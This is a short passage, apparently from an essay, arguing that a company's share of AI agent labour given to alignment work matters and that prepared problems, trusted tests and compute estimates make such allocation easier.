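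As AI labour grows, how a company divides it comes to matter more than any single hire. If a company has agents equivalent to 10,000 researchers, each percentage point it moves to alignment adds the equivalent of 100, at least for work that agents do well. Managers can agree to such a move more easily if a human researcher has a well-prepared problem, a trusted test and an estimate of the computing power needed. Without any of these, even a company that wants to assign more agents to alignment may not know what work to give them.
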